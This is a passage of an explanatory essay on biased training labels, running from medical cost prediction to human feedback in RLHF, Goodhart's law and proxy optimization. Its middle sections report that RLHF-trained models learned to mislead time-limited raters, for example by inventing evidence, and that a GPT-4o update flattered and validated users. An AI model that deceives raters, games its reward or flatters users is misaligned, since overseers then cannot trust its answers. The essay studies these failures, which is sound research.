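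### Correcting the label with outside knowledge

Dropping a feature discards information, and the ideal model in the table gives the neighborhood a small negative weight. Mikhaeil and colleagues propose keeping the feature and modeling the error in the label. They treat each person's true outcome as unknown and write equations for how the label arises from it. The data alone can't determine all the parameters in those equations, so the researchers have to set some using other knowledge.

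In the policing simulation, this method predicted behavior about as well as a model trained on the true behavior, and its errors no longer depended on the neighborhood. However, the researchers had given it nearly correct values for the neighborhood's effect on behavior and behavior's effect on arrests. Wrong values made the predictions less accurate, and a wrong value for the neighborhood's effect also brought back the bias. People disagree about that effect, and Mikhaeil and colleagues accept that supplying correct values may be unrealistic for crime. A developer can still use their method to try several values and see how much the scores change, which is more informative than leaving the assumption unstated.

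Diabetes is a better case for the method because researchers can find undiagnosed cases with blood tests. Mikhaeil and colleagues cite an estimate that 29% of Americans with diabetes who lack health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If a group of 1,000 insured people and a group of 1,000 uninsured people each had 100 cases of diabetes, doctors would have diagnosed 84 of the insured cases and 71 of the uninsured ones. A model trained on diagnoses would then estimate average risks of 8.4% and 7.1%. Dividing these by the share of cases diagnosed in each group, 0.84 and 0.71, gives the correct risk of 10% for both.

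The actual method, which is more elaborate, uses the published estimates to set how much more severe diabetes has to be before an uninsured person gets a diagnosis. The researchers tested it on a national health survey that recorded both diagnoses and blood sugar. The corrected predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the true disease status, and were better than those of ordinary models with or without insurance status as an input.

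The correction worked without blood tests for the people in the training data, but somebody must have tested undiagnosed people to produce the estimates. A statistical correction can thus work with a small amount of clean data, but it still needs some. It may also be unlawful in some settings, because the model has to treat people differently by group. Mikhaeil and colleagues raise this problem for characteristics such as race but don't resolve it.

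### When the replacement is biased too

The diabetes figures suggest that the health care study's count of active chronic conditions could also miss illness in patients with less access to care, because it too relies on diagnoses. Everyone in that study had insurance, so the gap between 29% and 16% doesn't carry over directly, but other factors also affect access to care.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, work out what an auditor can learn about one label from a second. They consider labels that result from the true outcome, as a diagnosis results from a disease, and call such a label unbiased if it doesn't depend on group among people with the same true outcome. An auditor who has an unbiased label can test the model's scores against it. If people with equal scores differ by group on that label, they also differ by group on the true outcome. Without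 further assumptions, finding no difference on the label doesn't show that the true outcome is also the same across groups, because a noisy label can hide a real difference.

Diagnoses probably fail this test. The blood pressure and blood sugar readings in the health care study come closer to passing it, because they don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis. They are still imperfect, since a hospital only has a blood test result if the patient came in and someone ordered the test. But both the readings and the diagnoses showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the diagnoses also understate the difference. So the evidence that the cost model was biased holds up well.

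A model retrained to predict recorded diagnoses reproduces any gaps in those diagnoses. Suppose doctors record all of White patients' chronic conditions but only 90% of Black patients' (an invented figure). A Black patient would then need about 4.4 conditions to get the same score as a White patient with four, compared with 4.9 in the earlier example with costs. Relabeling would remove about half of the gap, but a test against recorded conditions would show no gap remaining.

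Patients' reports of pain would also fail the test of Mhasawade and colleagues if the target is knee damage, because stress can make the same damage hurt more and some groups live with more stress. The label was usable anyway because the network's only input was the X-ray, which doesn't show stress. The network could still have learned to infer patients' race or income from the image and predicted pain from that. In the study, however, its predictions tracked pain even among patients of the same race, income or education, and did so better than the radiologists' grades. A flawed label can therefore do less harm when the model has no access to the cause of the flaw.

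### Problems that a new label leaves in place

Some faults in outcome data have little to do with what the label measures. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies five sources of "target variable bias" in models that help people make decisions. The last column of the table applies the paper's definitions to relabeling.

| Source | What goes wrong | Does relabeling help? |
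|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The recorded outcome differs systematically from the target | Yes, if a closer label exists |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | No, if they changed the new label as well |
| Selective labels | The outcome is known only for people who received a certain decision | Only if the new label is available for everyone |
| Selection bias | Past decisions left some groups over- or underrepresented in the outcome data | Only if the new label covers the missing people |
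| Confounding | Something the model can't see influenced both the decision and the outcome | No |

A better label doesn't correct for the effects of past interventions, which are easy to overlook. Suppose some patients have a 40% chance of a medical crisis without a nurse and a 10% chance with one. If a hospital has always given them nurses, its records will show a risk of 10%. A model trained on those records will rate these patients as safe, and a hospital that follows the model will take their nurses away. Replacing costs with a perfect measure of health wouldn't prevent this, because the patients really were healthier with a nurse. This was probably a small problem in the health care study, since very few patients enrolled.

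Bail decisions involve both selective labels and confounding. A court learns whether defendants commit new crimes only if a judge releases them. Even a complete record of crime would not reveal what detained defendants would have done if released. Judges may also act on something they notice in the courtroom that is missing from the files. Released defendants would then be safer than detained ones who look the same on paper, and a model trained on the released group would underestimate the risk of the detained group.

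Statisticians have methods for these problems too, but each needs its own assumption. One approach uses the experts' decision as the label in cases where experts consistently agree, and the recorded outcome in the other cases. This can reduce both measurement error and selection bias, but only if the experts are right when they agree.

Guerdan and colleagues separate tasks in which the decision affects the outcome from tasks in which it doesn't. All five sources of label bias can arise in the first group, but only measurement error matters in the second. The second group includes predicting human ratings, such as whether people find a comment toxic. Relabeling should therefore work best in the second group, as long as a better label exists. Their framework doesn't cover models that generate text or are trained with reinforcement learning.

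### Conditions for a successful repair

The cases suggest six conditions. Failing one doesn't make relabeling useless, but it limits what a new label can achieve.

1. The people responsible agree on the target. Hospitals that disagree about whether to prevent emergencies or treat the sickest patients will need different labels.
2. Somebody has recorded a closer label or can collect one, for at least a sample of cases. This was possible for knee pain and diabetes, but not for crime.
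3. Among cases with the same true outcome, the new label depends less on group and other features than the old one did. A measurement obtained in some other way should confirm this, as blood tests can for diagnoses.
4. The inputs contain information about the target, and the training data include the groups that the old label served badly. The knee network lost about half of its advantage without Black patients.
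5. Past decisions had little effect on the outcome or on whose outcome was recorded.
6. The cases stay the same once the model is in use. Researchers tested all the repairs described so far on existing data, and a knee looks the same on an X-ray whatever score the network gives it.

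## How does human feedback become a biased label?

When a rater picks one of two answers, the developers record the choice, but they want to know what the rater would think after careful thought and with all the facts. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes this as a general difficulty with data about people. The goal depends on a mental state, but the data contain only behavior, so anyone using the data has to infer the mental state from the behavior. Mullainathan also co-wrote the health care study, and the paper extends that study's argument from medical bills to clicks and expert judgments.

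Their main example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that learns what a household eats and reorders it. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and controls it by buying only small bags. The chips always disappear, so the pantry orders bigger bags, and the owner eats more than they want to. The pantry predicts very well what the owner will eat, and more data would improve its predictions, but they still wouldn't show what the owner would rather eat. Likewise, a cost model can predict costs more accurately without measuring illness any better.

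Kleinberg and colleagues also describe an audit of Facebook's Feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States, it ranked posts by Black friends lower for White users, and vice versa. In India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users. Differences in users' interest in the content didn't explain this, because users valued both groups' posts about equally when researchers asked which ones they wanted to see. The paper's explanation is that people scroll and click quickly, without much thought, so biases they wouldn't endorse affect what they click on. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, which people use more deliberately, didn't show the same pattern. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

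Expert judgments have a similar problem. Some research suggests that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A model trained on their readings learns from all of them, usually without any record of which ones were made by tired radiologists. Ratings of chatbot answers combine both problems, because raters often make them as quickly as clicks but developers treat them as considered opinions.

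### Length and a confident tone

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were verbose or assertive. Suppose raters judge quality correctly but also give an answer half a point for every extra 100 words (an invented figure). They compare a short answer with one that is 300 words longer and one point worse in quality. The longer answer gains 1.5 points for length and loses one for quality. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters therefore choose it 62% of the time, and a reward model that fits their choices perfectly scores it half a point higher. Length plays the same role here as living in the countryside did in the clinic example.

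Length is harder to deal with than a home address, though, because a longer answer is sometimes better, for example when it includes a warning or a step that the shorter one left out. Some of the reward for length is therefore deserved, but the ratings don't show how much. The policing example had the same problem with neighborhood, since whether to use it depended on its relationship with crime, which was unknown. Raters may not be the only source of the preference for length. In the label-swapping experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, scores followed length most closely when the labels contained no information about preference.

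Medical cost is a reasonable clue to illness when patients have similar access to care. A confident tone is a similar kind of clue to accuracy, because people who sound sure of something often know more about it. But a language model can write a wrong answer in the same tone as a right one, so for a rater judging its answers, tone loses most of its value as a sign of accuracy.

### Agreement with the user

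Chatbots often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. The data support a weaker version of the usual explanation that raters like being agreed with and that their preference labels therefore reward agreement.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than the rejected ones. The two groups did not differ on two other measures of sycophancy, one of which concerned how an answer framed the problem. A good answer to someone in distress may include emotional validation, so this result alone doesn't show that the raters were wrong.

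*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) looked more closely at whether the agreement was deserved. It measured how validating the preferred answers were in three sets of human comparisons. Raters often favored the more validating answer in two of them, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, but often penalized it in the third, Community Alignment. The average effect was small and often largest where agreement was appropriate. Preferred answers in the first two sets were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to agree inappropriately, and there was almost no difference in the third.

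*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found even less direct reward for flattery. When exactly one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Models trained on such data could still pick up sycophancy, and the paper concludes that the signal is spread thinly across many comparisons that look harmless.

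Human feedback could become a biased label even if raters make no errors. Suppose users' claims are correct 80% of the time and raters always choose the right answer. The answer that agrees with the user then wins 80% of comparisons. A reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones will learn to score agreement about 1.4 points higher, even when the claim is false. *From Preference Data to Personalization* makes a similar point, that a dataset can reward validation for the right reason and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward.

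Every label here is right, unlike in the cost case, where the label itself was wrong for many patients. The problem is that the reward model lacks the knowledge to generalize correctly from the labels. Replacing the raters wouldn't help, but a reward model with more factual knowledge might.

### Raters who cannot check the answer

Wen and colleagues tested how well people can judge answers when time is short. In the reading task, 35 people recruited on the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). They could see the passage, a language model's choice and its argument for it. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests.

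The researchers compared models before and after RLHF. They trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model built for the task and one with a reward model built from general Chatbot Arena preferences. The last two columns of the table count only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Raters' error rate before | After | Wrong answers approved before | After |
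|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After ordinary RLHF, people approved of the models' answers more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. Wen and colleagues concluded that the training had taught the models to persuade people of wrong answers, for example by inventing evidence or making more consistent arguments.

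That conclusion is now in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri (ICLR Blogposts), describes serious faults in the experiment's code. In the reading task, the reward model was never given the passage, so it had no way to reward correct answers. The model in training received so little of the passage that about 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the text it had, so it could hardly learn to do more than sound correct. When Chandna and Fluri supplied the full passages and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only the version with the general reward, and they didn't repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead, but they think these results provide little evidence of how often it happens in practice.

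The figures from before training are more reliable, because the raters did have the passage. They chose the wrong one of two answers about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were experienced readers and earned twice as much for a correct decision, but they had so little time to check that their choices contained very little information about which answer was true.

The programming task also shows that the raters shared many of the same mistakes. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other, but at only 0.49 with whether the program passed the full set of tests. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed only to the extent that each tracked the truth, and their verdicts would have correlated with each other at about 0.24 (0.49 squared). One reason for the shared mistakes may be that raters tended to write only two or three simple tests per program,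 which would miss failures on large or unusual inputs. Averaging the verdicts of more such raters would raise the correlation with the truth to about 0.62 at most.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argues that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable," so the model that best predicts ratings will also predict the errors. The online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses this argument. One participant adds that "bias" is a misleading word because it suggests data that are only a little off, while ratings can be very far off in some situations.

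The comparison with cost supports that objection. An analyst with the medical records could estimate the average shortfall in spending on Black patients and adjust for it. But the gap between ratings and quality may be close to zero for a question the rater can check at a glance and very large for one that takes an expert an hour to check, so no single correction would work for both.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

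OpenAI's problems with ChatGPT in April 2025 are better evidence that biased feedback can affect a real product. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided the behavior wasn't acceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

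OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it can favor more agreeable answers. It believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Other changes, such as those to how the model used its memory of past conversations, may have contributed. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so it's uncertain how much that data contributed.

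Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

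The A/B test couldn't show whether the model was too flattering because it relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model will score well both in training and in the test. Checking the cost algorithm against costs had the same flaw, because costs were also the label it was trained to predict.

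Chandna and Fluri distinguish between feedback from users and feedback from annotators, whom developers pay to compare answers. A user who wrote a business plan may badly want to hear that it is brilliant, while an annotator comparing two replies to it has no stake in the plan. This difference may help explain why agreement has a small effect in some preference datasets when OpenAI saw a large one.

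### Social bias in reward models

Reward models, like the health care algorithm, can treat groups of people differently. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) examined 27 reward models and related systems. One of its tests uses 2,123 pairs of sentences that could follow a short text. In each pair, one sentence contains a stereotype and the other contradicts it, and the test records which gets the higher score.

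The average result can be very misleading because opposite tendencies can cancel out. Skywork-8B, a widely used reward model, gave the stereotyped sentence the higher score in about 51% of pairs, which looks neutral. But the rate was 64% for pairs about gender and 58% for professions, compared with 43% for race and 40% for religion. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 significantly favored gender stereotypes and none significantly favored their opposites.

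The results also depend on the test. Another model, ArmoRM-8B, had the strongest tendency toward gender stereotypes of the five that the researchers studied in depth. But it showed almost no overall preference between male and female versions when they instead took sentences about people in various occupations and changed only the pronoun. On that test, Skywork-8B favored the male version in 73% of pairs, and two other models favored the female version.

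The study doesn't show where the biases come from, so we can't conclude that the raters' prejudices caused them. The five reward models learned from partly overlapping preference data, yet their pronoun biases point in different directions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore suspect that much of this bias arises by chance in individual training runs. For race and religion, the base language model predicted the results better than the reward model's rank on a standard benchmark did.

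Obermeyer and colleagues could attribute the bias to the cost label because they retrained the model with different labels and changed nothing else. A comparable experiment for human feedback would train several reward models from the same starting point on the same answers, rated by different groups of people. Without such an experiment, we know that reward models have social biases, but not how much of that bias comes from the labels.

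### Error, disagreement and the wrong question

A preference label can fail to reflect quality because raters make mistakes, disagree, or are asked the wrong question. These causes are easy to confuse, since the record in each case shows only which of two answers the rater chose.

Mistakes are the simplest way human feedback becomes a biased label. A student who approves a faulty program would reject it if they saw it fail. The closest equivalent in medicine is a missed diagnosis.

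The cost label is an example of asking the wrong question, since even accurate bills don't show how sick a patient is. A thumbs-up has the same weakness. It may accurately record that the user liked a reply, but the user wasn't asked whether the reply was true or would still seem helpful a month later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

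Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, show that people's choices can change even when their goals stay the same. They had people compare short stretches of a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. One stretch may have earned more points so far, while the other shows better decisions. Most RLHF methods assume that people choose by the points earned. Training people to use a particular standard brought their choices close to it. In a separate test, changing only the wording of the question also moved choices toward the intended standard, but the effect was statistically significant only in some settings.

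The experiment compares standards for judging sequences of moves, and those standards mostly coincide for a single chatbot answer. But raters of chatbot answers also have to interpret what "better" means. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators overrode their own judgment when they believed their answers would shape a learning system, and they suggest treating ratings as survey responses, which depend on how the question is asked, rather than as direct observations of a stable preference.

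### When there is no single preference to recover

Disagreement among raters is a deeper problem, because there may be no correct label. If 60% of raters want blunt criticism of their writing and 40% want gentle criticism, the reward model will score the blunt answer about 0.4 points higher. It would learn the same gap if every rater wanted blunt criticism on 60% of days, in which case the labels would be noisy records of one mild preference. But when the raters are split into two groups, a chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring answer will disappoint the same 40% of people every time.

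Sometimes no set of scores can represent a group's choices. Suppose three raters compare a short, a detailed and a reassuring answer to a medical question.

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Short | Detailed | Reassuring |
| Ben | Detailed | Reassuring | Short |
| Carla | Reassuring | Short | Detailed |

Three raters can each rank a short, a detailed and a reassuring answer consistently and still produce majority preferences that form a cycle. For example, two may prefer short to detailed, two detailed to reassuring, and two reassuring to short. A reward model can't reproduce these preferences because it would need to score each answer higher than the next around the cycle. The best fit to these choices gives all three answers the same score. Social choice theorists have known about this problem since the Marquis de Condorcet described it in the eighteenth century.

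Hospitals can also disagree about their target, but each can choose its own label. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference."

One person's preferences can be unclear too. A participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* cites psychological research finding that people's happiness during an activity poorly matches how happy they expected to be or remember being. He recalls theme park visits where he spent 95% of the time waiting in line, though the waiting makes up only about 30% of his memory. A rating given the next day would differ greatly from one given in line, and neither is obviously the right one.

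The participants disagree about how much this matters. One suggests that a huge number of examples could establish a good enough concept of happiness, even if nobody can define it exactly. The other replies that someone who can't say which of several things they want may still not be satisfied with just any of them. That seems right when the possible targets lead to different answers, as momentary pleasure and lasting satisfaction often do, but the vagueness is harmless when they all lead to the same answer.

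Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield give another reason to doubt that raters have a complete preference to record. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), they argue that the reward given to an AI system is incomplete in the same way as a contract. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation, and practically all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything or describe it in terms that a court could check.

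People manage with incomplete contracts because law, custom and common sense fill the gaps. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes gets no reward for avoiding it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to study how AI systems could draw on the norms and institutions around a contract, as well as how to write better rewards.

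On this view, some of the gap between ratings and the target would remain even if raters never made mistakes or disagreed. They can judge only the answers they see, and they may have no settled opinion about situations they have never considered. The comparison fits chatbots less well than the robot, because a language model learns a lot about law and custom from text before anyone rates its answers. But the model can still break a custom it has learned, and if raters don't notice, their labels won't discourage it.

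### What can be measured without a rater

The biggest difference from the health care case is that illness leaves evidence outside the billing records, such as blood pressure and blood sugar readings, while most chatbot answers have no comparable evidence of their quality outside raters' opinions. Someone who doubts a rater's opinion of a poem or of advice about a divorce can ask another person, but that person may share the rater's weaknesses.

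Raters' mistakes can be measured when there is a separate standard to check them against, as there is for a program that has to pass tests but not for a poem. Wen and colleagues could count the mistakes because each programming problem came with 34 tests on average, and three to five people had answered each reading question without a time limit. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example from baseball, where the rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle but umpires call a zone that is shorter, wider and roughly oval. A model trained on umpires' calls would learn the oval, and anyone could see the error by comparing it with the rectangle.

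Medical measurements can also involve human judgment. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a biopsy result is usually a pathologist's opinion. But the health care study's measures of illness all pointed in the same direction, while the evidence about the GPT-4o update conflicted. Users liked the update, some expert testers were uneasy about it, and OpenAI had no measurement comparable to a blood test for deciding which group to believe.

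## Is label bias a case of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is about measures that work reasonably well until people act on them. People can easily apply the name to biased labels too, because in both cases a number does not accurately measure what somebody cares about.

A useful test is whether the measure would be accurate if nobody used it. Ring sales tracked marriages fairly well until the imaginary government restricted them. But the hospital's bills would have shown $1,801 less spending on equally sick Black patients even if nobody had built a risk score.

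### Four variants of the law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four variants. In the table, G is the goal and M is the measure used as its proxy.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | M equals G plus random noise, so cases with a high M tend to have a lot of upward noise | The patients with the highest bills include many whom a sloppy clerk overcharged |
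| Extremal | M tracks G in the usual range but not at extreme values | A wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit |
| Causal | The person using M acts in a way that breaks its link with G | A teacher raises students' grades without teaching them more |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits M | In a popular story about colonial India, people breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

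None of these describes the cost label well. The extremal variant applies when a relationship holds for ordinary cases but fails for unusual ones, whereas the $1,801 figure is an average across patients with the same number of conditions, including ordinary ones. The causal variant would apply if the care program had changed patients' costs, but the researchers ruled out a large effect of that kind. The adversarial variant requires someone trying to influence the scores, and there is no sign that patients or doctors were.

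The regressional variant is harder to rule out, because every imperfect measure has some noise. But Manheim and Garrabrant model the measure as the goal plus noise (M = G + noise), with the same noise distribution for everyone, so their model has no term for one group's lower spending.

The closest match is a case they call an "ignored additional cause," in which something besides the goal also affects the measure:

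$$M \sim \text{normal}(X + G,\ \sigma^2)$$

Here M would be cost, G illness, and X access to care. Manheim and Garrabrant say that an ignored X makes regressional effects worse if it behaves like the noise the user expected, and can cause extremal effects if it doesn't. Both effects depend on selecting cases with a high M, but the cost label is biased even in the records of patients nobody has selected. By their definition, then, the bias isn't a Goodhart effect, since costs were just as closely related to illness the day after the hospital started using the model as the day before.

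### Two equally sick groups

The difference between noise and label bias is clearer if we add noise to the earlier example, in which each chronic condition adds $2,000 to yearly spending and one group spends $1,801 less at every level of illness. Only the $1,801 is real, and the rest of the example is invented. The number of conditions has the same average and spread in both groups. A patient's score is past spending plus random noise, and all the distributions are normal.

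Write r for the share of the variation in scores within each group that comes from illness. Patients who score d dollars above their own group's average then have, on average, r × d/2000 more conditions than that average. Now compare two patients with the same score. The one from the low-spending group is $1,801 further above their group's average, so the expected difference in illness is

$$r \times \frac{1801}{2000}$$

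The patient from the low-spending group has 0.45 more conditions on average when half the variation comes from illness, and 0.90 more when all of it does. Better prediction therefore doubles the gap but cannot widen it further.

Noise has the opposite pattern. A patient who scores $12,000 above average would have six extra conditions if the score were a perfect record of illness. The table shows how far the true average for such patients falls below six, alongside the gap between the groups.

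| r | Shortfall from noise at $12,000 above average | Gap between groups at equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.5 conditions | 0.23 conditions |
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.90 |

The shortfall also grows with the score, so it is only half as large at $6,000 above average, while the gap between the groups is the same at every score. Improving the model therefore reduces the regressional problem and makes the label bias more visible.

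Label bias and noise can be hard to separate in real data. Black patients in the hospital's data averaged 0.7 more conditions than White patients. Given that difference, even an unbiased score would leave Black patients sicker at equal scores, because noise shifts the expected number of conditions at each score toward the group's own average. At r = 0.5, this would add 0.35 conditions to the gap. The experiment with three labels avoids this problem.

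Making a program more selective changes who gets in, even though the gap at equal scores stays the same. Suppose scores in each group have a standard deviation of $6,000. If the threshold is the high-spending group's average, 50% of that group and 38% of the low-spending group qualify. If the threshold is two standard deviations higher, 2.3% and 1.1% qualify. The low-spending group's chances fall from about three quarters of the other group's to less than half, although the label is as biased as before. So selection pressure can worsen the harm from a biased label even if the relationship between spending and illness doesn't collapse.

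### Diagnosis codes, a measure that people pursue

The diagnoses recorded in Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people, are a measure that does behave as Goodhart's law predicts. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for each service, so recording an extra diagnosis usually earns them nothing. Under Medicare Advantage, the government instead pays private plans a monthly amount per member, and it pays more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses, so plans gain financially from each additional diagnosis.

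Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimate that people in private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have in traditional Medicare. Comparing the same people under two payment systems isolates the effect of rewarding the measure. Such an effect could not explain the $1,801 cost gap, because the hospital's patients had nothing to gain or lose from how much their care cost.

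MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the latest official estimate of the effect of coding. It projects that more intensive coding will make the risk scores of people in private plans about 10% higher in 2026 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The government reduces the plans' scores by 5.9% to compensate, but they remain about 4% too high, which costs $22 billion. The difference in coding was about 14% in 2024. MedPAC attributes the decline to a new payment formula, phased in over three years, that was designed to be less sensitive to coding.

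These numbers are disputed. A memo from the insurers' lobby group Better Medicare Alliance (Buck, 2026, *MedPAC*) cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare, who estimate the difference in coding at only 1.5% to 2%. In September, MedPAC's chair was still defending the commission's work at an insurance lobby event (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*).

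Not all of the extra coding is dishonest. MedPAC says that some plans document illnesses more thoroughly than doctors in traditional Medicare, that others submit fraudulent diagnoses, and that the data often don't show which is the cause. Some cases are fairly clear, though. The Villages Health System, a Florida medical group, was entitled to a share of what plans received for its patients. It reported itself for submitting invalid diagnosis codes from 2020 through 2024, according to the National Law Review's *The Villages Health System $541.5 Million Settlement*. Some of the codes allegedly came from changes made to medical records more than a year after the patient's visit.

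Upcoding is an example of Manheim and Garrabrant's cobra effect. How thoroughly doctors record diagnoses has always affected risk scores, but it mattered less when nobody profited from it. Once payment depended on the scores, plans had a reason to change how diagnoses were recorded. In both upcoding and the cost label, the measure had an additional cause that its users ignored. For the cost label, that cause already differed between groups of patients, while in upcoding people deliberately changed it.

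Medicare Advantage also has a problem that falls between the two. MedPAC attributes another $57 billion in extra payments to *favorable selection*, in which people whose risk scores overstate their spending join private plans more often. One possible reason is that some people use less care for reasons unrelated to health, which is the same kind of gap that biased the cost label. Plans can profit from this gap without altering any diagnoses, simply by enrolling more of the people whose scores are too high.

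Predicting the count of active chronic conditions reduced label bias in the health care algorithm, but the hospital had no reason to inflate diagnoses to raise scores. The count would be a much worse label if hospitals used it to compete for places in the program or for money.

### When the measure leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns the earlier comparison between rewards and incomplete contracts into a mathematical model. In the model, the world has L attributes, and people are better off with more of each. A resource constraint prevents all of them from being high at once, and each has a lowest possible value, or floor. The designers give an AI system a proxy that increases with only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The system then pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

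Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources for something the proxy rewards.

That doesn't yet make people worse off than they were at the start, because the gains could outweigh the losses. The main theorem therefore needs a further condition. Write s for a state of the world, U(s) for how good it is, and C(s) ≤ 0 for the resource constraint. For every level of utility u, the set

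$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}$$

has to be compact, which here means closed and bounded. In practice, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The theorem says that this condition holds if and only if optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any level you choose, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

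Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose all four start at 4.5 and can't fall below zero (invented values), so utility starts at 18. The system can first use the spare resources to raise revenue and engagement to about 5.5 each, which raises utility to 19.9. To raise the proxy further, it has to cut diversity and well-being, and by the time both reach zero, utility has fallen to 14.1.

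If each started at 3, however, the total would rise from 12 to 14.1, so people would be better off even with no diversity or well-being left. The philosopher Neth raises this objection in *Against Proxy Optimization*, arguing that the theorem guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, which they may not be in reality. He also considers the compactness condition too strict, because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get.

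Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor now and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present. The example meets this condition when each attribute starts at 4.5, because the highest possible total with well-being at zero is 17.3, which is below the starting total of 18. Actual Balance seems a better guide to when a proxy is dangerous, since it depends on what people could lose from their current position.

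Both versions assume that the system can trade the attributes off against each other freely, but often it can't. A recommendation system, especially one that isn't very capable, may be unable to raise the quality of engagement easily without also making the community somewhat better off. A more capable system would probably find more ways to raise the quality of engagement without benefiting the community, so a proxy that was good enough for a weak system could fail for a strong one.

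The model fits upcoding reasonably well, since a plan can spend money on coders that it could have spent on care. It doesn't fit the cost label, because the risk model only predicts costs and can't raise them at the expense of patients' health. Neth also distinguishes proxies that cover some of what people value from proxies that are merely correlated with it. Revenue and engagement are part of what the recommendation system's designers want, but a higher medical bill is not in itself good for a patient.

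### How large the errors can get

The damage from pursuing a flawed measure also depends on its largest errors. A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values become rare very quickly, as in the normal distribution, and heavy-tailed if they remain fairly common.

Selecting answers more strictly by a flawed score can raise their average quality at first and then lower it. In a crude invented example, answer quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score equals the quality, except that one answer in 1,000 gets 100 extra points by mistake. The top 10% of answers by score have an average quality of about 1.7, and the top 1% average about 2.4. But the top 0.1% are all answers that got the extra points, and their average quality is 0.

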